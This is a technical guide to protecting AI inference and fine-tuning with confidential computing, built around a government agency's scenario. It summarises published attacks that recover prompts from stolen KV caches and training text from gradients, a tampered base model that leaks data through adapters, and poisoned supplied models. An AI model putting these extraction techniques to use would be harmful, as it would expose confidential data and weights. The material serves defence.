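# Secure inference and fine-tuning for sensitive AI workloads: hardware, protocols and formal verification

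## What secure inference and fine-tuning protect, and the terms needed

Secure inference means running an AI model so that whoever operates the computer cannot read the questions, the answers or the model itself. Secure fine-tuning extends that protection to training an existing model further on an organisation's own documents. Both are needed because large models run on expensive specialised processors, which the owners of confidential data or models often rent or share. The main approach, called confidential computing, relies on processors with built-in isolation.

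Suppose a government agency wants to use a language model with 200 billion parameters, built by an outside supplier. The agency will fine-tune the model on secret documents and then serve it to 500 analysts. It doesn't want the supplier or the data centre's staff to see the documents, and the supplier doesn't want anyone to steal the model.

### What is on the machine

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers it learned in training, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with text. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights fill about 400 gigabytes, and anyone who copies them has the model. When an analyst sends a prompt, the software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers. The processor multiplies these vectors by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible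 next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To avoid redoing the work for earlier tokens, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, a key and a value, in what is called the KV cache.

Fine-tuning starts the same way, with training documents in place of prompts. The software measures how badly the model predicted each next token and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each adjustable weight that would reduce the error. It adjusts the weights, repeats the process with the next batch of documents, and periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Many organisations freeze the original weights and train only an adapter. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the software adds a correction (α/r)BA to each chosen weight matrix W. B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension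 r, usually between 1 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor.

The agency's project therefore puts these things within reach of an intruder:

| Item | When it exists | Whose secret | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | At every request | Agency | What the analysts ask, and the answers |
| KV cache | During a conversation, sometimes longer | Agency | The text of the conversation |
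| Model weights | Whenever the model is loaded or stored | Supplier | The model itself |
| Training documents | During fine-tuning | Agency | The documents |
| Gradients | At every training step | Agency | Passages from the current batch |
| Checkpoints | From the first save onward | Both | The model so far, and traces of the documents |
| Adapter | From the end of training onward | Agency | The subject of the documents, perhaps more |

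Prompts, documents and weights are obviously worth stealing. The rest looks like meaningless numbers, and the evidence that it isn't varies in strength.

The evidence of leakage is strongest for the KV cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks by someone who has the model's weights and a stolen cache. A cached value vector is the layer's input multiplied by a weight matrix, so the attacker can try to recover the input by inverting the matrix. This mostly fails on newer models, whose matrices aren't square. In a more effective attack, the attacker guesses the next token, runs the guess through their own copy of the model, and keeps the guess whose cache entry matches the stolen one. On five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from real chats, a calibrated version of this attack recovered the text almost perfectly from any single layer.

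The attacker does need the right weights or closely related ones. When the target was a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the public base model, the calibrated attack scored 0.87 out of 1 for word overlap at the first layer but 0.12 at the middle one. With weights from a different model generation, it failed outright. In the agency's case, the supplier's staff hold the base weights, so they are unusually well placed to read a leaked cache. Luo and colleagues add that services almost always keep the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the answers. Other intermediate values leak too. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes the near-complete recovery of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3.

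Gradients leak training text because they are computed from its token vectors. If a layer computes Q = ZW, where the rows of Z are the token vectors, then the gradient of the error L with respect to W is Zᵀ(∂L/∂Q). Every column of that gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors, so an attacker can search for text whose vectors fit. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) did this on models including Google's Gemma 3 4B. Against chatbot-style models, it still recovered more than 70% of the words after the victim had added mild noise as a defence. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text from gradients averaged over 128 samples, so large batches may not hide individual documents. Both papers studied federated learning, where several organisations train on their own data and send only gradients to a central server. The agency has no such server, but training spread over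 many machines also passes gradients between them, and someone tapping those links would see similar information.

Adapter gradients give an attacker less information. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that an earlier attack works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank r, which is rarely true. They avoided this limit by tampering with the base model before the victim downloaded it, so that token vectors passed through unchanged and appeared in the adapter's gradients. Their attacker also resets the adapter in every round and receives the gradients, which requires much more power than a supplier has after shipping a file. Still, the attack gives the agency a reason to check the supplied model.

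Finished adapters and checkpoints leak the subject of their training data more readily than its wording. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on data from five fields and tried to guess the field. The guesses were right 64% of the time from the model's outputs, 61% from its internal activations and 42% from the adapter's weights alone. Chance was 20%, and the error range for the weights was wide enough to include it. This was a small study on one small model. A more worrying result comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers 33 fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters. It runs text unrelated to the training data through each model before and after fine-tuning, then compares the activations. An AI agent given those differences was over 30 times better at identifying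 specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to pick public documents similar to the fine-tuning data. A news classifier trained on the picks reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random picks and 88% for the expert benchmark. If the fine-tuning documents were secret, a thief using this method would get only similar public ones, but that would still be harmful if the topic itself were secret. Stopping training early doesn't help much. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for estimating the mixture of training data from weights, which worked on early, converged and overtrained checkpoints of the small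 model GPT-2.

Researchers disagree about whether a fine-tuned model will recite its training documents word for word. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, argue that fine-tuning raises the risk because the datasets are small and valuable. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA fine-tuning is highly resistant to such extraction, even under a loose definition of memorising. Both could be right, because a model can also reveal which documents it was trained on without reciting them. Segal and colleagues cite an attack on LoRA that, given one document from the training set and one from outside it, would identify the training document about 77% of the time. It is therefore safer to guard adapters and checkpoints as closely as the documents used to train them.

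### Why ordinary encryption stops short

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, sorts data into three states in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data is at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states, because someone who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read the data without the key.

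The third state is harder to protect because a processor can't usefully multiply encrypted numbers in the ordinary way. To answer an analyst's prompt, it needs the unencrypted prompt and weights in memory, and it produces an unencrypted answer there. The machine's operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) control that memory, so whoever controls them can copy it while the model runs. The copy also exposes the keys for the encrypted disk and connection, which are in the same memory. The AI company Cohere states in its *Security Model* documentation that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Confidential computing*, links the growing concern to organisations moving their processing out of their own data centres and losing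 direct control of the data.

Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem. But it was still far too slow for large models when the AI company Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs looked at it in 2025.

### Who is hiding what from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) divides the people involved into three parties. (Pattern Labs now goes by the name Irregular.)

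- The **model owner** built or adapted the model. It wants the weights and architecture hidden from the other two.
- The **data owner** sends the prompts and receives the outputs. It wants both hidden from the other two.
- The **service provider** runs the machines, either in a cloud or on the customer's premises. It wants to host the work while being able to assure the others that it can't see their secrets.

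In the example, the supplier is the model owner, the agency is the data owner, and a cloud company or contractor might be the service provider. The roles can overlap. If the agency runs the model in its own building, it is also the service provider, and the supplier needs protection from its own customer.

A system may protect the data, the model, or both. Either protection depends on the program that handles the decrypted material, because that program could leak one party's secrets on behalf of another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the program's source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. One way to confirm this is for each party to build the program independently and compare the results.

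The paper does not cover fine-tuning, which makes the division less clear. The agency's adapter is useless without the supplier's weights, yet it carries traces of the agency's documents. A checkpoint that merges the two contains both parties' secrets, so neither can safely hold it alone. The paper allows that an organisation that adapts a model may count as its owner, but the agency and supplier would have to agree on that between themselves.

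### The basic terms

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor's hardware and memory that other software on the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as providing "a level of assurance", rather than a guarantee, of three properties: outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. The Consortium's threat model excludes lengthy invasive attacks on the chip itself and sabotage at the chip factory.

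A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, running inside a TEE. It can run existing software with little or no rewriting. However, the operating system and everything else in the virtual machine are inside the protected area, where a bug can do serious damage.

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the agency, it would include the processors and their firmware, the operating system inside the virtual machine, and the program that runs the model. The provider's hypervisor and administrators should fall outside it. If someone finds a repairable flaw, the maker can issue an update, and the machine must then prove that the update is installed.

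A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the loaded software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. A matching measurement shows which program is loaded, but not whether that program is any good.

*Remote attestation* lets a distant party check a machine before trusting it. The checking party sends a random challenge, and the hardware returns a report containing the challenge and the measurements, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Including the challenge prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, an internet standards body, calls the machine the attester. A verifier appraises the attester's evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the machine.

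*Key release* means handing over a decryption key only after attestation succeeds. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the TEE includes a fresh public key in its attestation report. A key management service checks the report and uses the public key to encrypt the decryption key, so that only that TEE can recover it. The weak spot is the service's policy, since anyone who can edit it can give themselves the key.

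In the agency's case, the supplier encrypts the weights, the agency encrypts its documents, and each keeps its own key. The provider copies the encrypted files to its machine and starts a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures the software as it loads. The supplier and the agency each request an attestation report and compare its measurements with those of the program they have both audited. If the measurements match, each releases its key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and documents inside the TEE, trains the adapter, and encrypts it before writing it to disk. If the provider loaded an altered program that logged the documents, the measurements would differ and neither party would release its key.

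### From phones to racks of GPUs

TEEs predate the current interest in AI. Phones had used them for payments and copy-protected media for over a decade by the time "confidential computing" became a popular term, according to ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Consortium Sets the Scene*. Intel's early version was SGX, which protects an enclave, a walled-off part of a single program. This suits small jobs such as handling cryptographic keys. A developer has to decide which code goes inside the enclave, and the build tools need protection too. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, researchers showed that SGX build tools were being downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

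Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP extended the boundary to the whole virtual machine, which made it practical to run a large body of existing software inside it. The terminology took time to settle. In November 2022 the Consortium revised its definition of confidential computing to require that the TEE be "attested", and a month later, in *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022), it urged vendors to use the same words for the same things.

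Large models also need GPUs, the processors that do most of the multiplication, and a TEE on the main processor doesn't by itself protect data that has moved to a separate chip. NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, added protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation and kept it in Blackwell. It counts the current Rubin generation as the third to have it. A 400-gigabyte model has to run across several of these GPUs, so the links between them also carry sensitive data. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover those links. NVIDIA now includes them in the protected area of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors.

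## Deciding which adversaries the system must withstand

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, which attackers it must withstand, and which attackers its owner has chosen to exclude. The agency needs one before it buys anything, because a vendor's security claims hold only against the attackers the vendor considered.

It helps to start with losses instead of attacks. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) compares the two approaches for an AI data centre facing a hostile state. Starting with threats leads to technical controls and a check on design choices, whereas starting with losses can guide those choices from the outset. The agency would suffer a loss if someone read the secret documents, learned what the analysts were asking, copied the supplier's weights or tampered with the model so that it misled the analysts, or if the service failed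 when they needed it.

The next step is to work out who could cause each loss, what they can access, and what must stay safe anyway. Each entry should be specific enough to test. For example, a technician alone with the rack for an hour must not be able to recover any training document, although the agency accepts that the technician could switch the machine off. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft threat and gap analysis that the US standards institute published in July, is an official starting point.

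### Five adversaries and what each can touch

The adversaries below run roughly from the least access to the most.

A remote intruder has only a network connection, which is enough to reach the analysts' login page, the inference service, the key management service and perhaps the computers developers use to build the software. Stolen passwords and unpatched bugs are common ways in. A TEE provides little protection against an intruder with an analyst's account, because it will decrypt and answer their prompts like anyone else's.

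Another tenant is a customer renting a different virtual machine on the same physical machine. The two virtual machines share processor caches and other hardware, so the tenant may learn something through a side channel, which leaks information through timing or memory access patterns instead of through the data itself. A bug in the hypervisor could also give the tenant control of the host, which is the physical machine and the provider's software on it.

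An attacker who controls the host has access to the hypervisor, the disks, the network and the administrators' tools. Confidential computing mainly addresses this adversary, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE. Even if the TEE works, this attacker can see encrypted files and the size and timing of messages, and can shut the service down.

An insider with rack access can touch the chips, cables, drives and memory modules. They might install an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records or alters the traffic. They might also tap the links between GPUs.

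A state can do all of this, and can also tamper with parts before delivery or legally compel the operator to cooperate. But experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated supply-chain attacks through software components as feasible even for weak attackers, and attacks through hardware as much harder for them. The agency should therefore worry about a poisoned software library even if it has ruled out attacks by hostile governments.

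### RAND's five security levels

The ranking depends on attackers' skill and resources as well as their access, since a bored technician and a technician working for a foreign intelligence service can touch the same rack. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) ranks attackers by skill, time and money. It defines a security level (SL) for each of five classes of attacker, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

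| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system, outside testing |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Machines not shared with other organisations, interfaces that make copying weights hard |
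| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network or a sealed device for the weights |

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Other tenants should no longer be a concern from SL3 upward, because the agency would have the machine to itself. A technician acting alone falls under SL3, but one with a foreign intelligence service's tools and money falls under SL4 or SL5.

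The levels are informed judgements, and nobody has measured how well they work. RAND interviewed 32 experts and collected 38 ways to steal weights, eight of which it judged likely to be feasible only for state-level attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights.

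RAND also warns against judging security by the price of an attack. A state that has already built its tools can reuse them, so its next operation may cost far less than the first. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines its goal partly in economic terms, as making the reading of a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack", but an attack that is uneconomic for a criminal may be cheap for an intelligence agency.

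### What levels 4 and 5 require of a TEE

At SL4, RAND requires three assurances about the TEE, and they carry over to SL5:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that auditors have examined in advance. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

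The requirement about keys rules out the arrangement described earlier, in which the supplier keeps the key and releases it after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that models at these levels effectively need a key management service inside the TEE. They add that this is hard to build on some current systems, which lack permanent storage or a reproducible source of confidential random numbers. Even with such a service, if the supplier trained the model outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy of the weights existed there, and a thief could target that copy instead.

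Fine-tuning complicates the rule about code, because the program must output an adapter as well as answers. The agency and supplier would have to audit this output path especially carefully, because a malicious program could put stolen weights in a file labelled as an adapter.

SL4 also limits how much data can leave the protected machines, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year, with cables or other hardware enforcing the limit. RAND advises treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because a compressed or partial copy could still be useful to a thief. The agency's 400-gigabyte model would then count as 40 gigabytes, and a 5% limit would allow 2 gigabytes of output a year. Divided among 500 analysts over 250 working days, that comes to 16 kilobytes each per day, or roughly 2,700 words. This might be enough for short answers, but not for drafting long reports.

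The limit protects the agency's documents far less. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, so two analysts could take them out within their combined daily allowance. RAND's levels are for weights, which are hard to steal partly because they are so large. Secret documents are more like the algorithmic insights (research techniques and know-how) that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. That study adds a separate set of levels for insights to the weight levels, and its experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spies, bribes and loose talk. The agency should use the RAND levels to guide protection of the supplier's property and set its own requirements for the documents.

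### Newer proposals for level 5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it described two possible routes. The first keeps the weights on a completely isolated network and lets no more than 50 gigabytes of data leave each month. That limit suits models larger than the agency's, which at four bits per weight could be copied out within two months. The second keeps the weights in a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights, and RAND knew of no such device.

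Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working with AI companies and security specialists. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft puts development and internal use of the model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Within this network, "Weight Enclaves" hold every system that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays in one building, runs only signed code, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. The GPUs must encrypt the links between them, resist tampering, and be able to block access by their own host.

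Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on outgoing data relies on the model being much larger than its outputs, and that models for which this isn't true need other controls. They also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The agency can already use government clearances and encryption equipment that private companies usually can't get.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic, saying that SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction), and relies on mathematical proof for critical components. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 report doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected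 system against a determined state with standard products, while the newer design limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and restricts physical access. That design still needs to be worked out in detail and prototyped, so its feasibility is an engineering judgement for now.

### The agency's assets against its adversaries

In the rest of the example, the agency's documents are valuable to foreign states, its 500 analysts have clearance to read them, and neither the agency nor the supplier fully trusts whoever runs the machines. The table shows the main attack routes that remain when the weights, documents and prompts are all in a TEE that works as designed.

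| Adversary | Prompts, outputs and KV cache | Model weights | Training documents, gradients, checkpoints and adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | A stolen analyst account, or a bug in the inference program | A bug in the program, or enough queries to imitate the model | A stolen staff account, or prompts that draw out what the model learned |
| Another tenant | Side channels in shared hardware | The same side channels, though the volume of data makes this slow | Side channels during training |
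| Compromised host | Message sizes and timing, or cache entries moved out of the TEE unencrypted | A badly set key-release policy | Unencrypted links between machines, or checkpoints saved without encryption |
| Insider with rack access | Probes on memory or GPU links | Probes on memory or GPU links | The same probes, or stolen drives if files are unencrypted |
| State | Any of the above, or a flaw planted in the hardware or software | Any of the above, or theft from the supplier's own offices | Any of the above, or a recruited analyst or engineer |

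A TEE makes the most difference in the middle of this table. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the host could copy everything in all three columns. Security in the top row depends mostly on careful programming and account security, and in the bottom two rows on who can get near the hardware and who made it.

### Choosing between a private facility, rented hardware and encrypted computation

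Owning an isolated facility gives the agency the most control over the lower rows, because the facility has no other tenants or outside administrators and the agency decides who enters the room. RAND recommends its high-security design for national security work in particular. However, fixed software makes regular fine-tuning awkward, and the building does not protect the supplier, whose model now sits on a customer's premises.

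Renting confidential hardware is quicker, and the agency doesn't have to build a facility. It is suitable if the worst attack the system must withstand is a compromised host. In 2024, RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet SL4 but that a more specialised service might. It wanted the customer's machines to have at least a separate room.

Computing on encrypted data would be the best defense against an insider or a state with physical access to the servers, because the hardware would never hold the unencrypted data. The obstacle is that this method is slow on large models.

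The agency's most convincing choice is to combine an isolated facility with confidential hardware. Walls, guards and the air gap keep outsiders away from the machines, while the TEE stops the agency's own administrators from accessing the supplier's weights. The SL5 draft likewise requires GPUs that protect the weights from their host, even on an air-gapped network. The agency pays for both, and to meet SL4 it must still find GPUs whose protection covers physical attacks.

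### When the threat model leaves someone out

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of a threat model that omits the cloud provider. A model owner encrypts its weights and stores the key in the provider's own key management service, with a rule that only the TEE may use the key. Besides the risk, mentioned earlier, that someone edits the rule, the provider could bypass it, since it runs the service, and steal the weights even if every TEE worked correctly. Moving the key service to a machine that the model owner controls prevents this, but the owner then has to build and defend that service.

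Threat models also commonly omit physical attackers. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. A buyer worried mainly about a technician with physical access could therefore buy a product that fully meets its specification and still have no assurance of protection against that technician.

The threat also depends on where the machines are. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country stealing weights in secret. RAND says weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also treats the risks of foreign sites as distinct from those of domestic ones. If the agency rents machines abroad, the local government may be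 able to order the operator to give it access to them.

Published frameworks also have gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* covers data centres with a single owner and tenant that train frontier models, which is a simpler arrangement than the agency's. RAND's list of attacks leaves out the poisoning of training data because its subject is theft. An agency that copied the list would miss the possibility that a supplier, or someone who had broken into the supplier, could ship a model with a hidden flaw. The TEE would still protect that model, and attestation would succeed. The SL5 draft covers theft, tampering and attacks that put a system out of action.

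Those attacks need not involve a computer. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China would delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts if a race for advanced AI grew tense. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends moving the supply of key components to more trusted countries. The agency can't do that alone, but it can keep spare parts or arrange a second site.

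## Choosing processors and accelerators that isolate the workload

The agency needs a main processor (CPU) to run the operating system and handle the documents, and GPUs to run the model. Both must keep out whoever operates the machine. The agency has to choose them together because NVIDIA's GPU protection works only alongside a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, such as one with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

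### How TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor creates a temporary encryption key for that machine alone. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory modules and decrypts it as it is read back. The data is readable inside the CPU, so programs run as usual. Neither the hypervisor nor someone who steals a memory module can read the virtual machine's private memory.

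Memory encryption alone doesn't stop the host from corrupting a virtual machine's data. The hypervisor normally decides which page of physical memory (usually 4 kilobytes) each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to. It could overwrite a page, or swap two pages so that the software acts on the wrong data. AMD prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and at which address. The CPU checks this table and raises a fault if the host tries to write to a page that a virtual machine owns or if the mapping doesn't match. This is the "secure nested paging" in SEV-SNP, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends it over plain SEV because of such attacks. Intel instead removes the private part of the address map from the hypervisor's control, so every change must go through a trusted program called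 the TDX module.

Intel signs the TDX module, and the CPU runs it in a special mode that the hypervisor can't reach. AMD uses a separate small processor on the same chip for comparable jobs, such as managing keys and measuring the virtual machine at launch. Both components are part of the trusted computing base, so a bug in either could expose every confidential virtual machine on the server.

A virtual machine also has to communicate, so it marks some pages as shared. Because the host and its devices can read those pages, the virtual machine must encrypt whatever it puts there. It typically protects network traffic with TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, and files with disk encryption.

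The host keeps considerable control over the virtual machine. The cloud provider Verda says that on its SEV-SNP machines, the hypervisor can schedule and stop a virtual machine but can't read its memory or registers. The host also allocates the memory, so it can watch which pages the virtual machine touches and when, which is a side channel. Neither product's memory encryption guarantees freshness, so an interposer that replays old memory contents may go undetected.

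### AWS Nitro and Arm CCA

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a different design called Nitro. Dedicated cards in each server handle networking, storage and management, so the hypervisor on the CPU does little more than allocate processor cores and memory. A customer can also split off a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine with its own cores and memory. The enclave has no disk or network connection and communicates only with the virtual machine it came from.

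Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nitro as an example of a system designed to prevent operator access entirely. AWS promises this in its service terms, and a third party has reviewed the design. But AWS's cards and hypervisor are part of the trusted computing base, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to protect a virtual machine from the provider's hypervisor. Nitro therefore suits a customer who trusts AWS as a company but worries about individual administrators or other tenants. The Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that AWS has formally verified, strengthens the case for trusting Nitro's software.

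Arm's version is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Its confidential virtual machines are called realms. The hardware assigns every page of memory to one of four "worlds" and stops an ordinary hypervisor from reaching pages in the realm world. A small trusted program manages the realms, much as the TDX module manages Intel's virtual machines. CCA is a specification that other companies build into their chips, so a buyer has to check what a particular chip implements, including whether each realm gets its own memory encryption key.

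### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

A CPU's protection covers only its own memory. Data travels to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. Engineers commonly use analysers that record everything sent over this connection. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected area across PCIe to the GPU.

1. An administrator switches the mode on. The GPU stores the setting in a small memory chip and applies it at the next reset, which also wipes any data left by the previous user.
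2. The GPU boots. A security processor on the chip runs each piece of firmware only after checking NVIDIA's signature on it.
3. The GPU closes off most of its memory, for example 90%, as a "compute protected region". It also blocks the CPU from all but a few of its control registers.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, sets up an encrypted session with the GPU through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret without sending it across the connection. They derive separate keys from it for commands and for data.
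5. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it. The GPU accepts work only after the software has then marked it as ready.
6. The driver moves encrypted data back and forth while the model runs.
7. At the end, the GPU destroys the session keys and wipes its memory before another virtual machine can use it.

The sixth step depends on bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. For example, after the virtual machine decrypts a block of the supplier's weights in its private memory, the CPU encrypts the block again under the session key and writes it to a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted block, checks it, and decrypts it inside the protected region. Answers return the same way. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

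The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message that exposes any alteration. It also mixes in a counter that both sides advance with every message, so identical messages look different once encrypted. If an attacker captures a message and sends it again, decryption fails because the GPU's counter has already advanced.

These counters eventually run out, and heavy use of one key gives an attacker more material to work with, so the software should replace keys regularly. However, NVIDIA (2025) warned in its August release notes that its multi-GPU mode for Hopper couldn't change keys during operation. The only remedy was to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. The single-GPU mode for Blackwell also lacked key replacement in that release.

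#### What the mode switches off

Performance counters help programmers speed up their code, but they could also reveal what a GPU is processing. Confidential mode disables the counters and the debugging port. It also lets a server's management controller read only anonymous information about the card's health from the GPU. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on.

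According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in developer mode will fail attestation but starts up already marked as ready for work. An operator whose program checks only for the ready mark could therefore use the GPU by mistake. To prevent this, the agency and supplier should make key release depend on the attestation report itself.

Existing AI programs mostly run unchanged in confidential mode. However, in the August 2025 release, the mode was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. When fine-tuning across several servers, GPUs therefore had to exchange gradients by a slower route. Programs also couldn't register their own memory for direct GPU access, and some ways of sharing a GPU between programs were unavailable.

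#### What outsiders can inspect

Most of this system is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how it works on an H100, a Hopper GPU, from patents, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They couldn't establish which of two security processors on the chip produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. Both processors are in the trusted computing base, so the uncertainty doesn't affect security, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm.

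They were more concerned about complexity. NVIDIA added protection to a system that already moved data between CPU and GPU in several ways, each with its own format, and each now needs its own safeguards. The GPU also depends on the virtual machine that controls it, so an intruder who takes over the virtual machine controls the GPU too.

### Where memory encryption stops

Accounts differ on whether NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say that data stays encrypted in the memory of a B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. Gu, Stephen and colleagues say that the H100 relies on access control alone, and this is correct. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor and holds unencrypted data behind a hardware firewall. The threat model excludes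 an attacker who cuts open the package and probes the connections inside, which could easily destroy the chip.

NVIDIA's documents suggest, but don't confirm, that the B200's memory is also access-controlled but not encrypted. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur covers both generations and describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU. One passage mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but the paper describes no mechanism for encrypting HBM. The release notes of the same month mention encrypted video memory for only one product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the processor package and easier to probe. Asad and Grunseid's sentence is weak evidence to the contrary, because they were measuring speed and took the security claims as given. The agency should assume that the B200's memory is access-controlled only, and ask NVIDIA for a written answer on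 whether it is encrypted.

| Where the data is | How it is protected |
|---|---|
| Private memory of a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine | Encryption and page ownership checks |
| Bounce buffer in shared memory | Encrypted contents, which the host can copy but not read |
| PCIe connection between CPU and GPU | Encrypted contents |
| HBM on an H100 | Access control only |
| HBM on a B200 | Probably access control only |
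| External video memory on an RTX PRO 6000 | Encryption |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | No encryption |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | Encryption, with suitable software |

The difference matters against a technician with laboratory equipment, but not against an attacker who controls the host through software, because the firewall blocks that attacker either way. RAND's SL4 requires protection against physical attacks, but NVIDIA's white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The RTX PRO 6000 wouldn't solve the agency's problem either. Its 96 gigabytes of memory are slightly too little for a 200-billion-parameter model even at four bits per weight, and NVIDIA supports only one of these cards per confidential virtual machine.

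### Links between GPUs

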